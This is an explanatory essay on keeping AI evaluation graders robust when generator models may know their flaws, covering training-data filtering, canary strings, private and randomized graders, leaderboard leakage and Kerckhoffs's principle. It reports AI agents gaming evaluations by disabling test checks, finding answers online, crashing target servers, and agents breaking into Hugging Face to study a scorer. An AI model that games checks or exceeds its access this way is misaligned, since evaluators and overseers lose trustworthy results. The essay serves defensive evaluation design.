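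Planting false information looks less promising than either method. O'Brien and colleagues rewrote the target papers with incorrect biology and added these versions to the training text. They found no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and the false papers often raised the models' scores, perhaps by making the vocabulary familiar. A developer who added invented descriptions of checker flaws to obscure the real ones would have little reason to expect better results.

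### From biology to checkers

No published experiment appears to have removed descriptions of checker flaws from a pretraining corpus and then measured whether the model exploited checkers less. Chen and colleagues suggest filtering out research papers that describe how models could carry out reward hacking, deception or sabotage. Rathi and Radford expect their results to extend to text about evaluations and monitoring. Neither team tested this. Tice and colleagues filtered out most discussion of AI, but their test questions did not involve a checker.

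O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, but not for *propensities*, such as toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests, which don't require specific knowledge. To check this, they attacked a model that another group had trained on text filtered of toxic and harmful material. It resisted harmful fine-tuning only slightly better than an unfiltered model, and it was more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of harmful answers.

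On this view, a filter could keep a generator from learning that a proof checker mishandles a certain construct, but it could not be expected to remove a general tendency to exploit checkers. Later training can create that tendency anyway. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a comparison in which the language model DeepSeek-V3 used exploits at a rate of 0.6%, and R1-Zero, a version with added reinforcement learning, at 13.9%. Pretraining text is unlikely to explain the gap, because the two belong to the same model family, but a single pair of models is weak evidence.

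Even precise facts about checkers may be hard to filter. The biology filter depended on rare vocabulary, but a person can describe an exploit against a test suite with words like "test", "import", "exit" and "return", none of which would come close to passing the 40% rule. A soundness bug may involve a construct with an unusual name, but most documents containing that name will be manuals, source code and ordinary user questions. A developer who removed them all would have a model that can't use the proof checker.

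A write-up can also be very short. One comment in a long issue thread may contain the whole exploit, and a filter that works on documents has to remove the entire thread or leave the comment in. Removing only the comment's tokens would work better, if a classifier could recognize them. Models can learn from such fragments. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents.

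A model can also work out some of the missing knowledge for itself. If it knows how a test program starts, runs and reports, it can often see where the process might go wrong, whereas it can't deduce from general biology which mutations appeared in a particular experiment. Filtering is therefore most likely to work on facts that nobody would guess, such as an error in one version of a proof checker's kernel, and least likely to work on general tricks against tests. But maintainers can often repair an isolated kernel error directly, which weakens the case for filtering.

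This complicates the last step of the procedure, testing for the missing knowledge. A generator that correctly explains a flaw may have read about it or reasoned it out. Questions about arbitrary details, such as the version in which a bug first appeared, would help to tell which. To learn whether the filter makes a practical difference, though, the developer would have to give the generator the flawed checker and count how often it tries to exploit the flaw.

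The resistance to fine-tuning may not carry over either, because those 300 million tokens covered a whole field of knowledge, while a description of one flaw can fit in a paragraph. A developer would have to apply the same filter to everything the generator receives after pretraining, including code, transcripts of other agents, and the prompts used in reinforcement learning.

### How much gets through, and how much else goes

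Suppose that 200 documents describe one flaw, and that a filter catches each of them with a probability of 98%, independently of the others. The figure of 98% is realistic for a good filter on familiar text, since the keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* flagged about 98% of the labelled target papers. On average $200 \times 0.02 = 4$ documents survive. The chance that none survives is

$$0.98^{200} \approx 0.018$$

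or about 1.8%. The table repeats the calculation for other rates.

| Share of write-ups caught | Average number that survive out of 200 | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | Less than one in a billion |
| 98% | 4 | 1.8% |
| 99.5% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.95% | 0.1 | 90% |

To be fairly confident of removing every description, a developer would therefore need a filter that misses only about one write-up in 2,000. Real misses would be correlated, because copies of a forum post have the same wording and a filter that misses one will probably miss them all. For a given average miss rate, this correlation makes the filter more likely to remove every description than the table shows, but also more likely to miss many copies at once.

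Four documents may be too few to teach a generator anything. The hidden-objectives audit by Marks and colleagues used about 10,000 documents for each invented flaw, although nobody established that it needed so many. The important number is the minimum a given model can learn from, which probably falls as models improve.

A filter can also remove harmless text. Suppose that one document in a million is a write-up, and that the filter catches every write-up but wrongly flags 0.1% of the other documents. In a corpus of 410 million documents, like the one in *Deep Ignorance*, it would remove about 410,000 harmless documents along with the 410 write-ups.

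Wrongly removing 0.1% of the corpus would be a small loss, since O'Brien and colleagues removed 8.42% with their strong filter and the model's general knowledge barely suffered. But an error rate of 0.1% is hard to achieve. The most selective filter they used to train a model removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents, some of them correctly. A filter as crude as their strong one would remove about 84,000 harmless documents for each write-up of a flaw.

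The harm from wrongly removing documents also depends on their subject. The biology filter's mistakes included an article on a cancelled basketball tournament and a report on oil prices, both of which mentioned Covid, and a programmers' discussion of protecting compiled code from reverse engineering. A filter for checker flaws would probably make most of its mistakes on text about testing, sandboxes and proof checkers. If it removes many pages on a popular subject, a model can still learn the same things from other pages, but the web may have only a few pages about a small testing library.

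A second classifier could keep most of the harmless text that the first one flags. If it cleared 99% of those harmless documents and still flagged 98% of the write-ups, the filter would remove only about ten harmless documents for each write-up. However, the two stages together would catch only $0.98 \times 0.98 \approx 96\%$ of the write-ups, so about eight of the 200 would remain in the training text instead of four.

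### What authors of write-ups can do

Authors who publish a flaw can make their documents easier to exclude from training. A common method is to put a *canary string*, a long random sequence of characters, in every file and ask developers to leave out files that contain it. Developers can find these files with an exact search, which flags almost nothing harmless. The string also makes it possible to check a model after training. If the model can complete the string from its first few characters, it has probably trained on a document that contained it, although that document could be a page that only quotes the string.

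A canary string helps exclude only the text that contains it. Someone who summarizes or translates a write-up, or copies the important paragraph into a forum, will usually omit the string. A software project would also have to add it to the issue page, the release note and the test file for the same flaw. The string has no effect unless the model's developer searches for it when filtering training text.

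Restricting access does not require the developer's cooperation. WMDP-Bio provides its collection of target papers only to people who register, which keeps an ordinary web crawler from collecting it. Authors can also put exploits in an encrypted archive and print the password next to the download link. A person can open the archive in seconds, while a crawler that only saves the file gets nothing a model can learn from in pretraining. This does not prevent lookup, because an agent with internet access can use the password as easily as a person can. Both measures fail once someone posts the contents in plain text, and neither removes what is already in old copies of the web.

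Developers who filter have a similar problem with the documents they remove. O'Brien and colleagues did not release theirs, as a precaution. A set of documents removed for describing checker flaws would be a convenient catalogue of exploits.

Outsiders can rarely tell whether developers honour authors' requests. According to *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 blog post by the research group EleutherAI, some model providers report that they filter training text for safety, but none describes its methods, the amount removed or the effect. Developers who intend to exclude a text may also fail to do so. OpenAI acknowledged in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that parts of BIG-bench, a benchmark whose files carry a canary string, had accidentally got into the training data. Adding a canary string is still reasonable because it takes almost no effort, but the owner of a checker shouldn't assume that it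 worked.

### What a filtered model can no longer do

A model that has never read about cheating might overlook an exploit in another model's work, and it could be less useful to a maintainer who wants help with repairs. *EvalSafetyGap* points out that public reports of exploits are valuable to auditors because a reader can inspect both the scoring environment and the exploit. A model that audits checkers could learn from the same details.

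Research on toxic text gives this objection some support. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which models trained without toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to manipulate. The researchers who ran those studies suspected that a model has to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it.

Rathi and Radford looked for the same problem in medicine by training their models to refuse medical questions and answer all others. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Removing medical tokens instead produced a model that refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in other refusals. Rathi and Radford think this second model had learned to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. Consistent with this, the filtered models were poor at telling one field of medicine from another.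 By analogy, a generator trained on text filtered for checker flaws might learn to avoid suspicious code but be unable to identify the flaw that the code exploits, which a maintainer would want to know.

One reply is that a developer can supply the knowledge when a task needs it. Filtered models use information in the prompt nearly as well as unfiltered ones, and EleutherAI suggests giving trusted users access to a database of the withheld material. This would suit audits of checkers, since the auditing tool that Wang and colleagues built already works from a supplied list of flaw classes. But the questions in *Deep Ignorance* were easy for anyone who could see the abstract, whereas repairing a checker takes judgement about code. How well a filtered model would do at such repairs is untested.

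A developer could also keep two models, a filtered generator and an unfiltered auditor. This need not require pretraining twice. Rathi and Radford report that filtering achieves most of its effect early in pretraining, so they expect a developer could train the removed material back into a filtered model fairly efficiently. The developer would then have to keep the auditor's findings from reaching the generator through bug reports, comments in repaired code, or transcripts that end up in the next training corpus.

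## Keeping graders private, randomized and newly written

A grader's owner who can't filter a generator's training text can still keep the grader private, randomize it or write a new one. Evaluators often combine these measures, but each protects against a different kind of knowledge. A private grader hides its code and its tests. A randomized grader can be public except for the values used in the current run. A new grader doesn't have to hide anything, because it was written after everything in the training text.

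### Private graders

Tests can be hidden from a model during a task and still be public online. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software repairs, each task gives the model an issue from a public Python project and the code as it stood before the repair. Hidden tests then check the model's change. But the project published both the repair and the tests, so the model may have trained on them.

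OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a check for whether models had seen the benchmark's tasks in training. Researchers had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, adapting its approach over 15 turns. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. In one case, Gemini did so when given only the task's identifier.

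These models remembered answers rather than flaws, but remembered answers matter more when the tests are faulty. OpenAI had software engineers review 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% of them, about 82 tasks or 16% of the whole benchmark, had serious faults. In 35.5% of the reviewed tasks, the tests required details that the description left open, such as the name of a new function. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the description did not mention.

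An honest solution fails such a test unless it happens to include the missing detail, while a model that has memorized the repair can supply it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a particular parameter in Django, a web framework, and the model's reasoning mentioned that this parameter appeared around version 4.1. Private tests therefore have a drawback even when nobody leaks them. The generator can't see what the tests check, so the owner has to state every requirement in the task or accept that fewer honest solutions will pass.

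Models with internet access can also find any supposedly private material that is online. According to NIST, Scale AI found that models' performance fell by about 15% when it blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks. CAISI now runs its coding evaluations entirely offline. Models also use the internet for legitimate purposes such as reading documentation, so CAISI allows software installation and a list of approved sites in its cybersecurity evaluations, according to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*.

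In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman report the share of CAISI's logs in which an agent succeeded by cheating. These figures, which they treat as lower bounds, give some idea of how much cheating these precautions could prevent.

| Benchmark | How the agents cheated | Share of logs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security puzzles) | Searched online for answers and walkthroughs | 0.3% |
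| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's internal version | Crashed the target server by a generic attack | 4.8% |

The highest rate comes from the benchmark that includes private tasks. The agents were supposed to exploit a specified vulnerability, but the grader accepted the required outcome however they caused it. A generic attack works without knowledge of that vulnerability, so hiding the task's details would not have stopped it. The figures show that an agent can often succeed without anything a private grader hides, but they can't show what effect privacy had, because they don't separate private tasks from public ones and the benchmarks differ in other ways.

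Agents may also try to find out what is private. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. The evaluation group METR (2026) concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to understand the scorer rather than steal answers. The scoring code may therefore be more valuable to agents than the answer key, so guarding only the answer key may not be enough.

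### What verdicts reveal

Even a private grader reveals something about its tests with each verdict it returns. Suppose a hidden test has ten yes-or-no answers and the grader reports how many are right. A participant submits "yes" for all ten, then changes one answer at a time. If the score rises, the correct answer is "no"; if it falls, the correct answer is "yes". After nine changes, the participant can deduce the tenth answer from the total, so ten submissions reveal the whole key and an eleventh gets full marks.

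A less detailed verdict makes the answers much harder to find by trial and error. If the grader reported only whether all ten answers were right, the participant would have to search up to 1,024 combinations, taking about 500 attempts on average.

Real test sets are larger, but participants don't need to recover every answer to inflate a score. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies competitions on Kaggle, a website where participants submit predictions and a public leaderboard shows their scores on hidden labels. In the paper's simulated attack, a participant submits random answers, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. Each one matches the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages.

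With 4,000 hidden labels, a random submission that beats 50% does so by only about 0.6 percentage points on average. By a rough calculation, though, 1,000 random submissions would yield about 500 of these, and their majority vote would score about 61%. The participant would have learned nothing about the task. On fresh questions, the same method would score 50%. Blum and Hardt prove that the false gain grows at least in proportion to

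$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}$$

where $k$ is the number of submissions and $n$ the number of hidden labels. An owner who wants to allow four times as many submissions without a larger false gain therefore needs about four times as many labels.

Reusing a hidden test set can inflate scores even when nobody is trying to cheat. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst who builds a classifier from data with 10,000 random attributes, none of them related to the label. The analyst uses a hidden set of 10,000 examples to confirm which attributes look useful, then uses the same set to score the finished classifier. With 500 attributes, the classifier scored over 63% on the hidden set, although no classifier could do better than 50% on new data. A developer who repeatedly uses a private grader to choose between versions of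 a generator could get inflated scores in a similar way.

Both teams reduce the leakage by making the answers less informative. In Dwork and colleagues' method, the analyst also has a training set, which is not secret. If the results on the hidden set and the training set are close, the program confirms only that they are close. If they differ, it reports the hidden result with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. The hidden set can then support an enormous number of queries, as long as few of them reveal a difference.

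Blum and Hardt's leaderboard, the Ladder, publishes a new score only when a submission beats the participant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. Their upper limit on the error is proportional to $(\log k / n)^{1/3}$. If the number of submissions, $k$, rises from a thousand to a million, this limit grows by about a quarter, whereas $\sqrt{k/n}$ grows about 32-fold.

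This protection assumes that each participant has one account. A participant with several accounts gets a separate set of answers for each. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of hidden labels needed for a given accuracy then grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. Copies of an agent that can share their results would pose the same problem for a private grader.

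Leakage does not always occur. Blum and Hardt also examined 1,785 submissions to a real Kaggle contest on photo quality and found little sign of inflated scores. They suggest that participants who use the leaderboard only to see whether they have beaten their previous best are already, in effect, following the Ladder's rule.

Reinforcement learning leaves less room for error because the training program uses every verdict. It also can't easily adopt the Ladder, because if the grader reported only new records, most answers to a problem would receive the same result and the advantage formula would leave the generator with nothing to learn. Adding noise to the verdicts would make the grader harder to exploit, but it would also reward some bad answers and penalize some good ones.

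Training usually spreads its verdicts over many problems. Suppose a run scores a million answers to 10,000 problems, each with its own hidden tests. The generator gets about 100 verdicts on each set of tests, but the same scoring code produces all million verdicts. If that code has a flaw that works on every problem, any answer in the run could trigger it, and training would reinforce each answer that did. Individual test values are therefore likely to stay private longer than flaws in the shared code.

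### Randomized graders

Against a randomized grader, values from a leak or an earlier run are useless, so the generator has to submit something that works on inputs it has not seen. If a program is wrong on a share $p$ of the possible inputs, the probability that it passes $n$ independent random tests is

$$(1-p)^n$$

For a program that is wrong on 1% of inputs, this gives 37% for 100 tests and 0.7% for 500. The table compares other programs, including one that stops the tests from running and makes the checker report a pass.

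| Submission | Passes 100 random tests | Passes 500 random tests |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong on 10% of inputs | 0.003% | Practically never |
| Wrong on 1% of inputs | 37% | 0.7% |
| Wrong on 0.1% of inputs | 90% | 61% |
| Stops the tests from running | 100% | 100% |

The number of tests makes no difference in the last row, because the checker never compares an output with the expected answer. The agents in CAISI's logs that disabled checks in SWE-bench Verified would have succeeded with any test values. Randomizing tests protects against memorized answers and catches many ordinary mistakes, but it doesn't fix a structural flaw in how the checker runs the tests or reads their results. CAISI suggests adding hidden tests with different values to detect hard-coded answers, and treats protecting the scoring files as a separate task.

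The formula also assumes that the random draw covers the inputs where the program fails. In the leap-year exercise, a program might accept every year divisible by four. It would then be wrong about years such as 1900, which are divisible by 100 but not by 400. Three years in every 400 are like this, so the program is wrong on 0.75% of inputs and has a 47% chance of passing 100 random tests. If the checker draws only from the years 1901 to 2099, the program always passes, because that range contains no such year. The owner of a randomized grader should therefore add hand-picked difficult cases to the random ones.

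Repeated attempts weaken the protection too. A program with a 0.7% chance of passing 500 tests has about a 48% chance of passing at least once in 100 attempts if the checker draws new values each time. The owner can limit attempts, add tests, or require a program to pass again on a second draw.

The main drawback of randomization is that the checker needs the right answer to every question it might draw. A trusted program can supply the answer to a calculation. For some tasks, the checker can test a property instead, such as whether a list is in order and still contains the same items. Open-ended questions, such as those in medicine, rarely allow either method, so a randomized grader would have to draw from questions that already have rubrics written by experts.

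Random tests also make scores vary from run to run. To compare two generators, an evaluator can give both the same random tests, provided that neither has seen them before, and publish the values afterwards so that others can repeat the comparison. If the checker reuses values instead of discarding them after one use, they become a private test set and leak in the same way.

An evaluator can also randomize which tasks count. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, analyses this as a game between an evaluator and a model developer. If the evaluator announces a fixed set of tasks, the developer can train for those and neglect everything else, whereas drawing tasks at random from a set the developer doesn't know gives the developer a reason to train for every task that might appear. The analysis covers developers who train too narrowly rather than generators that exploit a flaw,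 but secrecy becomes less effective over time in a similar way.

The evaluator must choose how many tasks to draw in each round. With 25 pass-or-fail tasks, the score of a model that would pass half of the full set has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Drawing 100 tasks halves the standard error but reveals tasks four times as fast.

Truong and colleagues also give a limit on how much the evaluator can lose as the developer learns from the tasks revealed so far. In an idealized case where the developer knows every possible task and starts with accurate beliefs about which ones matter, the loss is at most

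$$\frac{4Bm}{m+N}$$

where $m$ is the number of tasks revealed, $N$ is the number of possible tasks, and $B$ is the largest difference that two models could show on any task. With 1,000 possible tasks and 25 revealed per round, the limit is about $0.36B$ after four rounds. After fourteen, it exceeds $B$, the largest loss that is possible at all, so it no longer guarantees anything. The real loss could be much smaller, since this is only an upper limit. To restore the incentive, Truong and colleagues conclude, the evaluator has to keep extending the set with tasks it did not previously cover.

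### Newly written graders

A model can't exploit a newly written grader by recalling write-ups about it, because none existed when the model was trained. This protection lasts until a later model trains on text about the grader. If the owner publishes the grader, an agent with internet access can look it up immediately. Keeping the grader private makes it useful for longer, but someone still has to write a replacement eventually.

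OpenAI recommends privately written benchmarks and points to its own GDPval, for which professionals write the tasks and trained reviewers judge the solutions, but it acknowledges that this takes a lot of resources. Developers who want thousands of tasks have usually extracted them automatically from existing software projects instead.

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark of longer software tasks. OpenAI's check found fewer and milder cases of contamination than in Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete repair from memory. However, the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and a second audit led OpenAI to withdraw its recommendation.

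OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of these tasks are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents under human supervision then judged 200 of them broken, while software engineers, five to a task, separately judged 249 broken. Many of the faults had also appeared in SWE-bench Verified, including tests that were too strict and requirements missing from the description. Both benchmarks take their tasks from the history of software projects, where people wrote the tests to check one particular change and could discuss anything that was unclear. The new tasks therefore had the same kinds of faults even though their content was new.

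Some of the tests also accepted incomplete work, which is a checker flaw in the sense used here. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. If the engineers are right, about 180 other tasks were broken mainly because of strict tests, missing requirements or misleading instructions. The best model passed about 587 of the 731 tasks, so it must have passed at least about 35 of those. It may have inferred the missing details from the surrounding code, or remembered or found the original repair. A high score on a new benchmark can't show which of these happened.

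New tasks can also inherit flaws from an old *harness*, the software that prepares the environment for each task, starts the generator's program, runs the tests and records the result. Harnesses take a lot of work to build, so benchmark designers often reuse a public one and write only the tasks. If that harness records an interrupted test run as a pass, every new task will have this flaw. A generator's training text may describe the flaw in connection with an older benchmark, and that description will still apply.

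An old leak has already reappeared in a newer benchmark. NIST recounts that users of SWE-bench Verified discovered agents could find information about later repairs in the project's stored history. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, later dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The cause may be shared code, but two teams could also make the same mistake independently, since both benchmarks give the agent a copy of a real project, which includes its history unless someone removes it.

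Writing a new harness as well would avoid the flaws of an existing one, but it would also lose the fixes already made to it. When the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) ran SWE-bench Pro on a shared framework called Harbor, its team found several problems in the framework and contributed fixes, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Other Harbor users can benefit from those fixes, while someone who writes a new harness may have to find similar problems alone. A reasonable compromise is to write the tasks from scratch, reuse a well-maintained harness, and check it against the published flaws of its earlier versions and of similar benchmarks.

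### Secrecy and outside inspection

Keeping a benchmark private shuts out auditors as well as generators. OpenAI did not create SWE-bench Pro, and it could find the broken tasks only because the tasks and tests were available. If the benchmark had been fully private, outsiders would have seen the score climb to 80.3% but could not have learned that nearly a third of the tasks were unsound. According to CAISI, community members could also work out how much the history leak had affected past results, because the SWE-bench project hosts public logs of submissions to its leaderboard.

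Outsiders can't reproduce a score from a private grader, and they have to trust the owner's account of how it works. This is a particular problem when the owner sells one of the models under test. Even an honest owner has less reason to look for faults that raise its own model's score, and outsiders can't inspect the grader to find them.

The owner of a private grader can still give access to selected people. Reviewers need solutions to recognize unintended shortcuts, so CAISI suggests that benchmark designers could share them, but only on request. Selected reviewers can find many faults, but the public has to trust both the reviewers and the owner who chose them. Each additional reader also makes a leak more likely.

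CAISI also suggests publishing data for a representative subset of tasks and keeping the rest private. This works well for common faults. If 30% of a large private benchmark is broken and the owner publishes 50 tasks chosen at random, an auditor who identifies every broken task in the sample can estimate the overall rate to within about 13 percentage points, with 95% confidence. That is enough to show that something is badly wrong. The sample is much less useful for rare faults, because a flaw that affects 1% of the tasks has about a 61% chance of not appearing in it. The owner must also choose the tasks at random, or let someone else do it, because a hand-picked sample could be much better than the rest.

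When owners can't share the tasks or the transcripts, CAISI recommends that they at least describe how they configured the evaluation and how they reviewed the transcripts for cheating. Readers can use this description to spot an unfair comparison, such as one between a model with internet access and one without, but not to spot a faulty test. CAISI learned from other evaluators' transcripts that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while they had not.

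An owner who replaces the grader regularly can also publish each version after retiring it. Outsiders can then check old results, and the published answers won't help anyone pass the current version. But if the next version reuses the scoring code, publishing that code would reveal to later generators how the current grader works.

The objection to secrecy is therefore weakest for test values and answers, which lose their purpose when generators know them. It is strongest for the harness and scoring rules, because a flaw there can affect every task and outside reviewers are likely to find some that the owner missed. An owner who publishes this code gains those reviewers, but has to write it so that a generator can read every line without finding a way to cheat.

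## Designing a checker on the assumption that its flaws are known

Cryptographers have long worked under a similar condition, because an enemy who captures a codebook can read all of it. A cipher turns a message into text that a recipient can turn back only with the right *key*, a short secret. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a cipher that an army's commanders would share indefinitely. One was that the system must not require secrecy, so that it could fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Another was that the correspondents must be able to remember the key without notes and change it whenever they liked.

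### What an owner may keep secret

Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to mean hiding the physical parts of a system, such as tables, dictionaries and machines, and not the key. He condemned the code dictionary that the French army then used. So many people needed a copy that the enemy might capture one in any battle, even if nobody was disloyal.

In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Claude Shannon based his mathematical theory on the assumption that "the enemy knows the system being used". This enemy knows every way the system can transform a message and how likely each key is, but not which key the sender chose. Shannon considered the objection that real enemies often know less. He replied that the assumption is pessimistic and therefore safe, and that a designer must expect the enemy to find out the system eventually. He added that any uncertainty about the system can count as part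 of the key.

On that basis, an owner can compare a hidden design with a random key. If an opponent considers eight designs for a grader equally likely, hiding the design adds $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits to the key, while a random 128-bit number adds 128. In practice, nobody knows how many designs an opponent would consider, whereas a designer can calculate how much work it takes to guess a random key. *Security by Obscurity*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), gives this as one reason why keys make better secrets than algorithms. Owners can also easily use different keys at different times and places, which limits the damage when one leaks.

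Petitcolas's *Kerckhoffs' Principle* gives the modern rule that everything except the keys is treated as public. A grader's closest equivalent to a key is the *seed* of a run, a random number from which a program generates the test inputs. The table applies this rule to the parts of a grader.

| Part of a grader | Treat it as | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring code and harness | Known | Many people hold copies, and a replacement takes a lot of work |
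| Past flaws and their repairs | Known | Release notes and issue pages describe them |
| The rule for drawing test inputs | Known | Shannon's enemy knows how likely each key is |
| A fixed set of hidden questions | Known eventually | Experts have to write the replacements |
| Passwords to the grading machine | Key | The owner can change them in minutes |
| The seed of one run | Key | Software can draw a new one every time |

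A fixed set of hidden questions is more like the army's code dictionary than a key, because many people handle it over a long period and the owner can't replace it in an afternoon.

A seed protects a grader only if the generator can't predict it. If the grader takes its seed from the clock in whole seconds, a submission graded within a known hour has only 3,600 possible seeds, and the generator could prepare for all of them. The grader should draw a long random seed after the submission arrives, keep it where the submitted program can't read it, and discard it after one use.

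Randomization thus belongs to both responses. It keeps the values of one run secret, and it still works after the generator has read everything else, though only against exploits that depend on those values. A grader that is safe only while its source code stays hidden fails Kerckhoffs's requirement. Security researchers call this *security by obscurity* and have opposed it for decades, as Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) recount in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*. The owner may still keep the code private as an extra precaution, provided the grader would remain safe if the code were published. Some checkers need no secret at all. For example, knowing a proof kernel's rules doesn't help a generator get a false proof accepted unless the kernel has a bug.

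### The argument for relying on a small secret

Applied to checkers, Kerckhoffs's reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Published flaws will reach the generator.
2. Large secrets that stay in use for a long time leak.
3. An owner can replace a small secret quickly.
4. The security of a checker should therefore rest on a small secret.

Published flaws don't reach a generator that works offline and whose training text is older than the write-up. But the owner of a checker seldom knows what text a generator has had access to, and being unable to rule out that it included a flaw is reason enough to repair the flaw. An unnecessary repair wastes effort, but if the owner leaves the flaw in place and the generator has had access to the write-up, the owner may have to throw out every result that the flaw could have affected.

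Kerckhoffs expected leaks because so many people held a copy. If 50 people can read a grader's code and each has an independent 1% chance per year of exposing it by accident, the chance of exposure within three years is $1 - 0.99^{150}$, or about 78%. But obscurity can last much longer when few people are looking. Ross Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent* describes the processors that banks use to protect cash-machine PINs. Their design was obscure, and for years hardly anyone outside the payment industry paid attention to them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. Obscurity had postponed the attacks without making the processors any stronger. We can't expect a similar delay for a grader used in training, because the generator tests it constantly.

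Kerckhoffs disagreed with some experts who argued that an army could accept a weaker cipher because it could always change the key. He called this a deceptive advantage that nobody should count on during a long campaign. Software removes the practical difficulty, since a grader can automatically draw a new seed for each submission. But a new seed doesn't repair a flaw in the scoring code, just as a new key doesn't repair a weak cipher.

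Even if all three premises hold, they show only that an owner shouldn't depend on a large secret. A small one is enough only if the rest of the checker is sound, and a cipher's designer can say much more precisely what that means. Shannon defines *perfect secrecy* by the condition

$$P(M \mid E) = P(M)$$

for every message $M$ and intercepted text $E$. In other words, the enemy's estimate of what the message might be is the same after the interception as before. Shannon proves that this is possible, but only with at least as many keys as there are possible messages. The corresponding claim for a grader would be that it accepts a proposal only if the proposal does what the designer wanted, and nobody has a mathematical definition of what a designer wants.

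How much this matters depends on the task. A proof checker's claim is precise once someone has written the formal statement. A grader that compares programs with a trusted function on random inputs can provide a probability, as long as the tests really run. A rubric for medical advice provides neither, and it may have more unlisted flaws than listed ones. Designing a grader on the assumption that the generator knows the published flaws protects it only against those flaws.

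Kerckhoffs was in a similar position. Writing more than sixty years before Shannon's definition, he thought a mathematically unbreakable cipher impossible under his conditions and asked only for one that was unbreakable in practice. Peter Swire's *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001) reports that modern cryptographers still regard survival under vigorous attack as a crucial sign of security. A grader's owner can use the same test, but someone has to judge whether an accepted answer is an exploit, whereas a codebreaker knows when they have read a message. Hiding the source code doesn't solve this problem. The unlisted flaws remain, and both outside reviewers and generators take longer to find them.

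### Design rules

Information about how a checker works lets a generator do the most damage when the generator's program runs inside the checker or can change the checker's files. The owner should therefore run each submission on a separate, disposable machine, send it only the test inputs, and treat whatever comes back as data. The owner should keep the expected answers, the seed and the code that decides the verdict on another machine. Many test suites load the submitted code into their own process to call its functions, so the owner has to rewrite those tests to pass only inputs and outputs between the machines.

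Isolation won't help if the checker uses claims in a submission without verifying them. Suppose a task asks for a short delivery route, and the generator returns a list of stops with a total of 412 kilometres. The checker should ignore the total, confirm that the list contains every stop, and add up the distances from its own map. This is usually much less work than finding the route.

Where recomputing everything would take too long, the checker can require the generator to submit intermediate results and then recompute a random selection of them. The selection stays hidden from the generator until it has submitted the results. If 10% of the results are false, a selection of 50 will include at least one false result about 99.5% of the time. If only one in 1,000 is false, a selection of that size will include a false result about 5% of the time. Random selection is therefore suitable only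 when a cheat would have to falsify many of the results.

The *trusted part* of a checker is the code in which a mistake can cause a wrong acceptance. It should be small enough for a reviewer to read in full, with conveniences such as formatting and progress reports kept outside it. A calculation in Anderson's *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) shows why. A hypothetical system has a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker needs only one bug and will find one in about a thousand hours. A defender who tests for a million hours will find about a thousand bugs, so the chance that these include the attacker's is about 0.1%. Repairing such bugs one at a time is therefore unlikely to stop the attacker, and the defender has to reduce the amount of code in which a bug matters.

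A checker should never accept a submission when a check fails to run. Crashing a test is often easier than passing it, and a generator that has read the harness may know which interruptions the harness records as success. The checker should accept only on positive evidence, for example that all 500 tests ran and passed. This rule will reject some honest work when a server breaks down, so the checker should rerun an interrupted test on a fresh machine before rejecting the submission.

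During training, an attempt that still interrupts the test on a second run should get the same reward as a wrong answer. If such attempts were discarded instead, a generator that can't solve a problem would do better to crash the test than to answer wrongly. Training makes a wrong answer less likely when other answers to the same problem pass, but discarding an answer carries no such penalty.

### Whether to publish flaws

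An owner who follows these rules has less to fear from a write-up, but other people may run older or weaker checkers with the same flaw. Anderson argues that, under certain assumptions, openness helps attackers and defenders equally. In his model, after a long period of testing and repair, the probability that the next test makes the system fail is about $K/t$. Here $t$ is the amount of testing so far, and $K$ depends on the initial quality of the code. Suppose that hiding the source code makes every bug $\lambda$ times harder to find. If only the attackers have this difficulty, their chance of success falls to $K/(\lambda t)$. But if the defenders also had to test without the source code, their testing was worth only $t/\lambda$, and the two effects cancel:

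$$\frac{K}{\lambda \cdot (t/\lambda)} = \frac{K}{t}$$

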